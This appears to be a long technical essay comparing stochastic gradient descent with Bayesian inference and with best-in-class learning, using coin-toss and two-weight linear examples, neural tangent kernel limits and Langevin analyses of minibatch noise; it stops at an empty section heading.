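# Does stochastic gradient descent learn like a Bayesian, or find the best predictor in its class?

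## Two standards for a learner

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the procedure that trains nearly all modern neural networks. A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as an image or the opening of a sentence, and returns an output, such as a probability for each label or each possible next word. The output depends on a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a score for how bad the network's outputs are on a collection of examples. For networks that output probabilities, the loss is usually the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the log-loss is 0.11 nats for an outcome given probability 0.9 and 4.6 nats for one given probability 0.01.

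SGD starts from random weights and repeats a small step. It takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch (the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest), and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the batch loss

The learning rate sets the length of the step. Adam and the other common optimisers are variants of this rule, which contains no prior beliefs or list of candidate hypotheses. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the training examples perfectly or nearly perfectly but give different answers on other inputs. So we cannot tell from the rule alone what a trained network will do with a new input.

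Statisticians know much more about two other kinds of learner than about SGD. A Bayesian learner gives weight to every hypothesis and shifts that weight towards those that predicted the data well. A best-in-class learner looks for the one hypothesis in a fixed set that will predict new data best. Both have guarantees, some of which hold even if every hypothesis is false, as is realistically always the case for photographs or human language. If SGD behaves like one of these learners, that learner's guarantees may also apply to trained networks. Otherwise, trained networks need different guarantees.

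### Two wrong coins

A hypothesis class is the set of predictors that a model can express by some setting of its weights. For example, a class might contain two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.3 and one that lands heads with probability 0.6. If the data come from a fair coin, the class is misspecified, or non-realizable, which *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines as meaning that no member of the class generated the data.

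The KL divergence measures how wrong each member is. It is the extra expected log-loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true:

coin 0.3: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.087 nats per toss

coin 0.6: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.020 nats per toss

The 0.6 coin is the best-in-class predictor, the member of the class with the lowest expected log-loss on new data. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, call it the projection of the true source onto the class. Its expected loss is 0.714 nats per toss. Of this, 0.693 is the irreducible randomness of a fair coin, and the remaining 0.020 arises because the class doesn't contain the fair coin, so more data can't remove it.

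Now let a Bayesian watch. The posterior is the prior weight of each hypothesis multiplied by the probability it gave to the data, rescaled to sum to one. Start with half the weight on each coin and toss 100 times, with 50 heads. The posterior odds are

(0.6⁵⁰ × 0.4⁵⁰) / (0.3⁵⁰ × 0.7⁵⁰) = (0.24/0.21)⁵⁰ ≈ 790 to 1

in favour of the 0.6 coin. The logarithm of those odds is 6.68, which is 100 times the gap between the two KL divergences. With 500 heads in 1,000 tosses the odds would be about 10²⁹ to 1. The Bayesian has found the best in class and has not found the truth, and becomes ever more certain of a coin that does not exist. More data does not generally cure this, as Jewson notes.

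Picking the coin with the lower loss on the observed tosses is called empirical risk minimisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a philosophical study of why networks generalise, separates two sources of error for a learner who does this. Approximation error is the loss of the best member of the class, and estimation error is the further loss from picking another member. Picking the 0.3 coin would add 0.067 nats per toss of estimation error. The learner picks it when 44 or fewer of 100 tosses are heads, which happens about one time in seven. With 1,000 tosses, the learner picks it less than once in 2,000 trials. When a class is small, enough data makes the best-in-class learner reliable, even if no member of the class is exactly right.

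### What the mixture guarantees

The Bayesian also has a guarantee that does not wait for large samples. It belongs to the Bayesian model average, the prediction obtained by averaging all hypotheses with their posterior weights, which is the same thing as predicting with a mixture of the hypotheses. Write π(h) for the prior weight of a hypothesis h, and h(x) for the probability that h gives to a whole sequence x. For every member h*,

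mixture(x) = Σ π(h) h(x) ≥ π(h*) h*(x)

−ln mixture(x) ≤ −ln h*(x) + ln(1/π(h*))

The inequality in the upper line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking negative logarithms gives the lower line. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the same property as a relative bounded loss. The derivation makes no assumption about where x came from, so the tosses could come from a fair coin, a machine with a memory, or an adversary.

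A learner's regret is its total loss over a sequence minus the total loss of the best fixed member of a comparison class. For the two coins, the mixture's regret is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however long the sequence, so its regret per toss approaches zero as the sequence grows. On the 100 tosses with 50 heads, the total loss is 71.36 nats for the 0.6 coin, 78.03 for the 0.3 coin and 72.05 for the mixture, which gives a regret of 0.692. The bound does not cover the fair coin, which is outside the class. The mixture's total loss exceeds the fair coin's by 2.7 nats on the same 100 tosses, and by about 205 nats on 10,000 tosses with half of them heads.

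The guarantee covers total log-loss and little else. The mixture now gives heads a probability of almost 0.6 and will keep doing so even though half the tosses land tails. Demski and Garrabrant add that a posterior may even oscillate forever without realizability.

A network's weights are continuous, so any exact setting has prior weight zero and ln(1/π) is infinite. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) uses the standard fix, replacing the prior weight of one setting with that of a neighbourhood of settings whose predictions agree within a small tolerance. The average regret per observation is then at most that tolerance plus ln(1/neighbourhood weight) divided by the number of observations. The paper proves this for a source inside the class, although the step of keeping only the neighbourhood's part of the mixture works for any sequence. A Bayesian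 therefore has little regret when learning a predictor that occupies a large region of weight space.

The other extension shows a limit of Bayesian mixtures. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, reports that for some uncountable classes that don't contain the true source, there is a predictor whose asymptotic regret per observation is zero, while that of every Bayesian mixture of the class is bounded away from zero. Ryabko advises taking a class large enough to include the source. But Vituri and Feder find that, under regularity conditions, the worst-case regret when the source may lie outside the class is approximately the same as when it belongs to the class. The difficulty of prediction then depends on how rich the class is and hardly at all on whether it contains the source.

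### Three meanings of "SGD is Bayesian"

People who call SGD Bayesian can mean different things, and the coins help to distinguish them. Suppose the only toss so far landed heads. The posterior puts 2/3 on the 0.6 coin and 1/3 on the 0.3 coin, and the model average gives heads a probability of 0.5, which happens to be the true probability.

In the weakest sense, SGD learns like a Bayesian if one trained network resembles one draw from the posterior, for example by having about the same error on new data as a typical draw. A procedure that always returned the 0.6 coin would pass this test, because that coin is a typical draw.

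A stronger claim is that if many networks are trained from fresh random starts, the proportion that end at each predictor matches its posterior probability. The procedure that always returned 0.6 fails this test, because a third of the runs should end at 0.3. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, can stand in for the Bayesian model average only if this claim holds. The mixture's bound does not apply to a single draw, even an exact draw from the posterior, because the average log-loss of the draws is never below the log-loss of their averaged prediction. After that single head, a random draw has an expected loss of 0.736 nats on the next toss, compared with 0.693 for the averaged prediction.

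Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so the frequency claim depends on what counts as a hypothesis. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, make the claim precise with a parameter-function map, which takes each weight setting to the function it computes. Suppose a network has two weights, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and behaves as the 0.3 coin when both exceed 0.5 and as the 0.6 coin otherwise. The class still has two members, but random weights give the 0.6 coin with probability 3/4 and the 0.3 coin with probability 1/4. These probabilities are the prior over functions. The mixture's regret is now at most ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats, against the 0.6 coin and at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, against the 0.3 coin. To get a posterior, Mingard and colleagues in effect draw weights at random and keep those that fit the training set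 exactly. They compare each function's probability under this posterior with the probability that SGD ends at it.

The remaining meaning is that, at each step of a sequence, the learner's forecast matches that of a Bayesian who has seen the same past. The learner may be SGD itself, forecasting each example before it updates the weights on it, or a finished network with frozen weights that reads a sequence and forecasts the next symbol. Genewein and colleagues studied the second case, training networks on sequences from many tasks so that the training data came from a mixture over tasks. The mixture is the unique minimiser of expected log-loss on such data, so a network that reached the minimum would have to forecast as a Bayesian over tasks does. For this to happen, they noted, some setting of the weights must compute the Bayesian forecasts, and training must find it.

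Their test used strings of 256 zeros and ones whose bias changed at hidden moments. Over 10,000 strings, the cumulative regret of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, matched that of an exact Bayesian algorithm. A transformer, however, had trouble from about position 256 onwards on a string of 512 symbols, twice the training length. The LSTM's result does not show that SGD treats weights in a Bayesian way, because the best predictor for those data was itself Bayesian, and ordinary loss minimisation found a close approximation to it.

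### Best in class, or wherever training stops

That result points to the rival standard, that SGD ends near the best predictor in its class. The textbook aim of SGD is close to this. *MCMC* (2025) contrasts SGD, which seeks a single low-loss setting of the weights, with Langevin sampling, a related noisy method that aims to sample from the posterior. But this aim doesn't guarantee the result. Empirical risk minimisation assumes that the minimum can be found, and SGD may not find it because it only follows the local slope downhill.

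A more deflationary claim is that SGD just stops at a point that depends on the start, the learning rate, the batch size and when the run ends. Suppose we replace the two coins with a single adjustable probability of heads, p, between 0 and 1. The class now contains the true value, 0.5, and with many tosses both the Bayesian and the best-in-class learner settle near it. Gradient descent that starts at 0.3, with a learning rate of 0.01 and the exact expected gradient instead of a batch, reaches only about 0.37 after ten steps. With enough steps it would reach 0.5, but only because this loss has a single minimum.

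With two coins and many tosses, the Bayesian and best-in-class standards also agree, because the posterior concentrates on the best member of the class. They differ when data are scarce or when many hypotheses fit equally well. A large network's size almost guarantees the second situation. Empirical risk minimisation doesn't choose between equally good hypotheses, so, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, the optimiser must somehow select one of the perfect fits.

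### The class a network uses

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how bad the ties can be. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced the training labels with random ones. An image network with about 1.65 million weights, trained by SGD, still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set. On test images it scored 9.78 per cent, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and no added regularisation (penalties or other devices meant to discourage overfitting), the same network scored 85.75 per cent on test images. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n points with d coordinates each. For the 50,000 training images, with 3,072 numbers per image, that is 103,072 weights, which is tiny by present standards.

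So the nominal class, everything the architecture can express, contains a function that fits each possible labelling of the training set. Neither standard is much use for a class this large. A low training loss no longer indicates a low loss on new data, so the usual argument for empirical risk minimisation fails. The mixture bound is also empty if the prior is spread evenly over all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings of the training images, because it then guarantees only a total loss of at most 50,000 × ln 10 nats, which is exactly the loss from guessing uniformly at random.

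The implicit hypothesis class could be informative. This is the much smaller set of predictors that a given architecture, starting distribution and training procedure reach with non-negligible probability. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why it cannot be a small set fixed before training. A small fixed set cannot match arbitrary labels, so training on random labels would have produced a high training error, and it did not. The implicit class must therefore either depend on the data or be a weighting over a very large set in which some functions are far easier to reach than others.

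Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, defends the weighting picture under the name soft inductive bias. (An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another when both fit the training data.) Wilson's example is a fifteenth-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It can fit complicated data, but when the points lie on a straight line it returns that line, because the higher-order terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. In tests on three regression problems, with training sets of different sizes, it did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such preferences exist but object to people finding them reassuring. They argue that theorems connect small classes with good generalisation, while they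 know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function. A preference for simple functions helps only if the data suit it, and somebody has to argue that they do. The two-coin mixture also depends on its preferences suiting the data, since its bound is tight for members with high prior weight and loose for the rest.

The spread of the implicit class can change greatly with the data. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained twenty networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, then twenty more on one fixed set of random labels. The networks trained on true labels mostly agreed with one another on unseen images. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images but gave confident, conflicting answers on new ones, and further runs showed that the label predicted for a given test image was uniformly distributed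 across random starts. Attri and Guth read this as a sign that networks use no inductive bias when they memorise. The experiments covered only one modest type of network, and the result is also compatible with a Bayesian account, since posterior draws should disagree about new images when the training labels carry no information about them. Testing whether the disagreement reflects a posterior or just the random starting point therefore requires comparing how often SGD reaches each function with that function's posterior probability.

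## Exact solutions: linear regression and very wide networks

For a linear model, we can calculate both sets of frequencies by hand, and they agree exactly. A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs, such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose its only training example has input (1, 1) and target 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits the example perfectly. These pairs form a line, and we can't choose between points on it from the example alone.

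### Projecting onto the perfect fits

If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error multiplied by the input. The input here is (1, 1), so every step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights and leaves their difference unchanged. If the weights start at (0.6, −0.2), their sum is 0.4, which is 1.6 too low, so training adds 0.8 to each weight and ends at (1.4, 0.6). This is the perfect fit closest to the start, or the projection of the start onto the line of perfect fits, because the direction (1, 1) is perpendicular to that line.

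Now give a Bayesian a prior that matches the random start, with each weight an independent Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 1. Write s for half the sum of the weights and d for half their difference. Under this prior, s and d are independent Gaussians with variance 1/2 each. The example fixes s at 1. Because d is independent of s, its distribution stays as it was, and the posterior is

w₁ = 1 + d, w₂ = 1 − d, with d Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 1/2

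So the posterior has mean (1, 1) and variance 1/2 for each weight. Gradient descent from a random start also sets s to 1 and keeps d. The perfect fits reached by many runs from fresh starts therefore follow the posterior distribution.

The argument carries over to any linear model with more weights than examples. Each gradient is a combination of training inputs, so training only replaces the part of the start that lies in the directions of those inputs. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a list y,

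end = start + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − X · start)

Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented this result as "sample-then-optimize" at the NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017). *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) restates their theorem that if the initial parameters are sampled from the prior and gradient descent runs to convergence on noiseless data, the final parameters are a sample from the posterior. The theorem holds even if the linear model is false, in which case gradient descent and Bayesian inference can both be wrong.

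Training from zero starts with s = d = 0 and ends at weights (1, 1). This is the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit closest to the origin, and it is also the posterior mean. One run from zero therefore gives the Bayesian's average prediction but not the uncertainty, which shows up as the spread of predictions across runs from random starts. Those runs all predict 4 for the input (2, 2). For (1, −1), their predictions have mean 0 and variance 2, the same as before training, because the training example gave no information about that direction.

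The match also requires each weight's learning rate to be proportional to its prior variance. Suppose the prior variance of w₂ is 4 instead of 1, and we draw the starting weights from this new prior. The posterior mean becomes (0.4, 1.6), since the Bayesian attributes more of the target to the more uncertain weight. Gradient descent with equal learning rates still averages (1, 1). If we make the learning rate of w₂ four times that of w₁, the runs move along (1, 4) and gradient descent matches the posterior again.

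Random batches do not change the solution here, because a batch gradient is also a combination of training inputs and the noise vanishes at a perfect fit. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) lists the conditions for SGD, including an exact fit and training examples with linearly independent features. The features cannot be linearly independent if the model has fewer weights than examples. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so its updates may not be combinations of the training inputs, and it can end at a different perfect fit.

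### Noisy targets and wrong models

So far the posterior has treated the target as exact. If targets contain Gaussian noise of variance σ², a Bayesian no longer fits them perfectly, but plain gradient descent still does. Two additions repair this. Before training, we add one random draw of noise to each target, and during training we penalise the distance from the starting weights:

loss = Σ (prediction − target − noise)² / 2σ² + |weights − start|² / 2

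With σ² = 1 and a noise draw of 0.5, the run from (0.6, −0.2) now ends at (1.3, 0.5). Over many runs, the end points follow the exact posterior, with mean (2/3, 2/3) and variance 2/3 per weight. If we leave out the noise on the target, the variance falls to 5/9. If we also pull the weights towards zero instead of towards their start, as ordinary weight decay does, every run ends at (2/3, 2/3).

*Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses a loss of this kind to sample posteriors with SGD, a method it credits to Papandreou and Yuille (2010). A closed formula also gives the sample as a prior draw plus a correction. But *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a thesis, notes that the computation for the matrix solve in that formula grows with the cube of the number of targets, so sampling by following gradients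 can take less computation.

When examples outnumber weights, usually no choice of weights fits every example exactly. As long as the inputs cover every direction, the squared error has a single minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from any start. The lecture notes *Linear regression* derive the linear predictor with the lowest mean squared error and introduce least squares to estimate it from data. Suppose inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is x², but the model can only predict wx. The best weight is 3/4, and it leaves an expected squared error of 0.0125 that more data can't remove. As examples accumulate, the least-squares weight approaches 3/4, so in this case gradient descent approaches the best predictor in its class.

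A Bayesian who assumes noise of variance 1 ends up in nearly the same place. After 1,000 examples the posterior for w centres close to 3/4 with a standard deviation of about 0.055, and it goes on narrowing around a line that is not the true curve. But the runs of gradient descent no longer disagree at all, since the start has stopped mattering. An ensemble of them would have no spread where the posterior still has some. (SGD with a fixed learning rate would keep jittering around the minimum, because different batches favour different weights.)

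### Very wide networks

A neural network isn't linear in its weights, but a very wide one behaves as if it were. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved this for gradient descent below a critical learning rate. As the width n of the hidden layers grows, the path of training stays within a distance of order 1/√n of the path of the linear model

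f(x) = f₀(x) + g(x) · (change in the weights)

where f₀ is the function that the network computes at its random start, and g(x) is the gradient of its output with respect to the weights at that start. The approximation works because a wide network can fit its data while each weight barely moves. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the first and last layers shrank in proportion to 1/√n, and in the layers between them in proportion to 1/n.

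Two functions then determine the result. The first is the kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the untrained network's outputs at x and x′ across random starts. Each output is a sum over very many hidden units with random weights, so by the central limit theorem the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Such a distribution over functions is called a Gaussian process, and in this limit the one with kernel K is the prior. The second function is the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′), which measures how far a training step on x′ moves the output at x. In the infinite-width limit, it is the same for every random start and stays fixed during training.

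Write X now for the set of training inputs. Training to zero squared error gives

trained network = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

while a draw from the Bayesian posterior is

posterior draw = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Both expressions start from the random initial network and correct it using its error on the training set. They agree if Θ is a multiple of K, which happens when only the last layer trains and the earlier layers keep their random weights. An infinitely wide network trained this way ends at an exact posterior sample. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls this case "That One Place Where Gradient Descent = Exact Bayesian Inference" and sets the last layer's learning rates equal to the starting variances, which makes Θ a multiple of K.

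When every layer is trained, the results no longer match the Bayesian answer. The two-weight model shows why if w₁ stands for the last layer and w₂ for how far all earlier layers have moved since training began. Then w₁ starts at random and w₂ starts at 0, but both can move. A start at (0.6, 0) ends at (1.3, 0.7). Over many starts, the end points have mean (1, 1) and variance 1/4 per weight. This differs from the answer of a Bayesian who is certain that w₂ is 0, which is (2, 0) with no spread. It also differs from the answer of a Bayesian who gives both weights prior variance 1, which has posterior variance 1/2 per weight.

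Lee and colleagues concluded that gradient descent on all layers draws from a Gaussian process that is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. With no training data, the networks have the distribution given by K, so K would have to be the prior. But after training on data, the average prediction depends on Θ. They note a possible exception for networks with an identity activation function and no bias terms, where the two kernels differ only by a constant factor.

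*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) supplies the missing randomness by adding to each network a random function that training cannot change. In the two-weight picture, this amounts to giving w₂ a random start as well. The added function has kernel Θ − K, so the network's starting function has kernel Θ, and each trained network is a sample from the posterior whose prior has kernel Θ. When targets are noiseless, standard ensembles already have the right mean for this posterior, but their spread is too small.

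The extra spread helped in some tests. When fitting a curve to 20 training points in two clusters, standard ensembles were too confident away from the data, while the repaired ensembles matched the exact posterior. Digit classifiers were also tested on images of a different kind. Repaired ensembles of ten networks had about 0.2 per cent more error than standard ones on ordinary digits, but on the combined images their error was more than 15 per cent lower among predictions made with confidence above 0.6. On colour photographs, there was no clear difference between standard and repaired ensembles in how error varied with confidence. According to He and colleagues, there is no general rule for when the wider spread will help, because in practice the models are always misspecified.

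### The cost of fixed features

In both kernel limits, the network's features (the quantities its hidden layers compute from the input) stay essentially as they were at the random start. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) call both limits "lazy learning" in their *Lecture notes* on the physics of learning. In the Gaussian-process limit the features don't depend on the targets, and the tangent kernel captures only weak changes in them. Helias, Lindner and colleagues regard feature learning as central to explaining why real networks perform so well and need fewer examples than the Gaussian process does.

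With fixed features, the spread between runs depends on the training inputs and not on the targets. Replacing the target 2 by 200, for example, leaves the variance of each weight at 1/2. Attri and Guth's networks disagreed far more about new images after training on random labels than after training on true ones. In a kernel limit, labels can produce such a difference only by changing the average prediction, because they do not affect the spread.

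Other theories allow the features to change. Some of them follow gradient descent itself through training. A Bayesian line of work instead describes the network at the end of Langevin training, which adds weight decay and fresh Gaussian noise at every step:

new weights = old weights − η (gradient + γ × old weights) + √(2Tη) × noise

Here η is the learning rate, γ the strength of the weight decay and T the temperature, which sets the size of the noise. With small steps and enough time, the weights settle into a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on their initial values. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that, when the loss is the summed squared error, this distribution is a Bayesian posterior with noise variance T/2 and prior variance T/γ. Setting T and γ to 2 gives the posterior with mean (2/3, 2/3) from the noisy example above. The derivation doesn't require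 a linear model, so the features can adapt to the targets.

*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to compare recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, with ordinary deep networks. The theory predicts that both form the same representations when the learning signal is weak, and that above a critical strength only the recurrent network develops representations that are correlated across time. In the paper's Langevin simulations, the representations approached the predicted ones as the networks got wider. The recurrent network also filled in steps of a sine wave that had no training targets, where the deep network predicted zero.

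These results concern Langevin training, which Bauer and colleagues describe as a naive approximation of SGD. According to *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026), the noise from finite batches depends on the remaining errors and is missing in some directions, whereas Langevin noise has the same strength in every direction.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, came closer to ordinary training. They derived the posterior over the attention pattern, meaning how much weight a transformer gives each position when it computes an output, for a one-layer network that has to copy the previous symbol of a sequence. With sequences of 25 symbols and standard softmax attention, the theory predicts a sudden jump from uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. Networks trained with Adam and networks sampled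 with Langevin noise both followed the prediction. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because every Langevin run began where an Adam run had stopped, although in theory the starting point makes no difference given enough time.

### Noise to zero, time to infinity

Lavie and colleagues also had to discard some Adam runs of linear attention, a simplified variant, because those runs were stuck in a poor local minimum. They explain that the theory requires this because its noise-free posterior comes from letting training time go to infinity and then lowering the temperature to zero. Noiseless gradient descent takes these limits in the opposite order, which can give a different answer.

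If a loss has two equally wide valleys, with lowest losses of 0 and 0.1 and a ridge of height 1 between them, the long-run odds in favour of the better valley at temperature T are e^(0.1/T) to 1. That is about 2.7 to 1 at T = 0.1 and 22,000 to 1 at T = 0.01, so the posterior concentrates entirely in the better valley as T approaches 0. But the typical time to climb out of the worse valley grows like e^(0.9/T), which is about 10³⁹ at T = 0.01. Without noise, a run never gets out, so if half of the random starts lie on the worse side, half of the trained networks stay there, regardless of that valley's posterior probability.

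The long-time and zero-temperature limits give the same result in either order if there are no bad valleys. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) proves that every local minimum is a global one for one family of networks trained with a weight penalty. Gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps) then matches the zero-temperature limit of Langevin training at long times. According to the paper, training without the penalty should not be expected to give the same result, because the analysis takes time to infinity before shrinking the penalty to zero. The two-weight model behaves the same way. If we penalise weights away from zero and weaken the penalty only after convergence, every start leads to (1, 1). Without a penalty, the run from (0.6, −0.2) ends at (1.4, 0.6).

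All the exact matches in this section use squared error. With log-loss and classes that a linear model can separate, no finite weights minimise the loss. The weights grow without limit as gradient descent turns towards the classifier with the largest margin, so there is no perfect fit to project onto. For their theory to apply, He and colleagues trained their image classifiers by regression on the labels. We also can't use an exact solution to work out how far a finite network, with changing features and ordinary batch noise, is from the solved case.

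## Minibatch noise analysed as posterior sampling

In the exact solutions, all the randomness comes from the starting weights, and the random choice of batches doesn't change the result. Another way to get a posterior relies on the batches instead of the starting weights. If a model can't fit every example perfectly, each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, so with a fixed learning rate the weights never settle. Their values late in training might then be draws from a posterior.

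### Langevin dynamics

The argument starts from Langevin dynamics, the noisy training rule that led to a posterior for squared error in the previous section. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, state the same result for log-loss. If C is a weight setting's summed log-loss on the training set minus the logarithm of its prior density, the posterior density is proportional to e^(−C). In the long run, Langevin dynamics at temperature T visits each weight setting with a density proportional to e^(−C/T), which is the posterior when T = 1. At other temperatures, it is a tempered posterior, with the likelihood and the prior both raised to the power 1/T.

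Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, computes each gradient on a batch to save time and adds noise to each step. As the steps shrink, the added noise outweighs the batch noise and the distribution of the samples approaches the posterior. Ordinary SGD has only the batch noise. Smith and Le note that SGD would also be Langevin dynamics if its batch noise had the same strength in every direction and at every weight setting.

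### Near one minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out what happens with the noise SGD actually has, for a run that has settled near one minimum. They assume that the batch noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is constant near the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is a quadratic bowl. The weights then move like a particle on a spring that receives random kicks. Their long-run, or stationary, distribution is a Gaussian around the minimum, and its covariance Σ solves

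AΣ + ΣA = (η/B) C

Here A is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, C is the covariance of the gradient across individual examples, η is the learning rate and B is the batch size.

With a single weight, we can derive this directly. Put the minimum at 0. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηA and adds noise of variance η²C/B, so the variance V settles where V = (1 − ηA)²V + η²C/B. For small steps and N training examples,

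SGD variance = ηC / (2AB)

posterior variance = 1 / (NA)

The stationary variance of SGD equals the posterior variance when the learning rate is η = 2B/(NC), where B is the batch size, N is the number of examples and C is the gradient variance. For B = 32, N = 10,000 and C = 1, that learning rate is 0.0064. The curvature of the loss cancels, so the same rate works whether the loss is steeply or gently curved.

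People usually choose learning rates for speed and accuracy, without considering this equation. At a rate of 0.1, the SGD variance in this example is about 16 times the posterior variance, as if the temperature were 16. Ten times as much data would reduce the posterior variance tenfold but leave the SGD variance unchanged.

### Two directions

With more than one weight, tuning the learning rate is no longer enough to match the posterior, because the gradient noise C equals the curvature A for a log-loss model that is right about the data. For example, suppose a model gives a fair coin probability 0.5 of heads. The derivative of the log-loss with respect to that probability is −2 after heads and +2 after tails, so its variance is 4. The second derivative is also 4 after either outcome. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) proves the general case by twice differentiating the equation that sets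 the sum of a model's probabilities to one.

If C = A, the matrix equation gives SGD a variance of η/(2B) in every direction. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. With 10,000 examples, the posterior variances are 0.00001 and 0.001. Mandt and colleagues derive the learning rate that brings SGD's distribution closest to the posterior in KL divergence, which is about 0.00127 here. It gives SGD a variance of 0.00002 in both directions, which is twice the posterior variance in the steep direction and a fiftieth of it in the flat one. The data constrain the flat direction least, so a Bayesian is most uncertain there, and SGD greatly understates this uncertainty.

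Using a separate learning rate for each direction, 0.00064 and 0.064, solves the problem. In general this means multiplying the gradient by a matrix proportional to the inverse of C, and under the four assumptions the samples then come from the exact posterior. Mandt and colleagues tested this on linear and logistic regressions with at most 11 features. With one well-chosen learning rate, the KL divergence from the posterior was 18.7 on wine data, 0.47 on skin colour data and 1,001 on protein data. With the full matrix it fell to 0.7, 0.005 and 1.8 respectively. But for a network with a million weights, the matrix would have 10¹² entries. A smaller version with one learning rate per weight, similar to Adam, only reduced the protein figure to 678.

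### Misspecification and flat directions

The equality of noise and curvature depends on the model being right. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, give a simple counterexample, estimating a mean by least squares. Least squares is log-loss for a Gaussian of variance 1, so the curvature is 1 whatever the data are. But the variance of the gradient noise is the variance of the data, and more data doesn't bring it closer to 1.

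Suppose the data have two coordinates with variances 4 and 0.25, but the model assumes variance 1 for both. The posterior then has variance 1/N for both means. SGD with η = 2B/N has variances 4/N and 0.25/N, which are the variances of the sample mean across fresh datasets. SGD's spread is more accurate than the posterior's here, but only because the curvature is the same in both directions. Mandt and colleagues also analyse averaging the weights over one pass through the data. When the learning rate isn't too small for the flattest direction, the averages have variance of about C/(NA²) along each direction. That is the posterior variance if the model is right and the variance across fresh datasets if it is wrong.

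Trained networks depart from the equality in a way that moves SGD further from the posterior. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that training labels are fixed, so a classifier can match its training data exactly only by giving every label probability 1, which requires infinite weights. They measured noise and curvature within single fully connected layers and found that the noise grows roughly as a power of the curvature, with the power between 1 and 2, close to 1 for squared error and higher for log-loss. If the power is 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 10 times the SGD variance, but its posterior variance is 100 times smaller. SGD could match the posterior only if the power were 0, as it is in Langevin dynamics.

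Earlier, Thomas and colleagues trained small networks on 7 × 7 pixel images and found that noise and curvature soon aligned almost perfectly, although the noise was larger in scale. This agreement is weaker support for posterior sampling than it seems, because the steepest directions dominate their measure of alignment, while the posterior is widest in the flat ones.

In nearly flat directions there may be no stationary distribution at all. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, derived that the variance there grows in proportion to the number of steps, and they saw this split between confined and drifting directions in vision and language models. They also found that treating SGD as continuous motion can fail badly at realistic step sizes. In their one-weight example, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a curvature that averages 1 and varies between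 batches with variance 3.5, the continuous approximation predicts a finite spread, but the variance of real SGD grows exponentially.

### Batch size as a temperature

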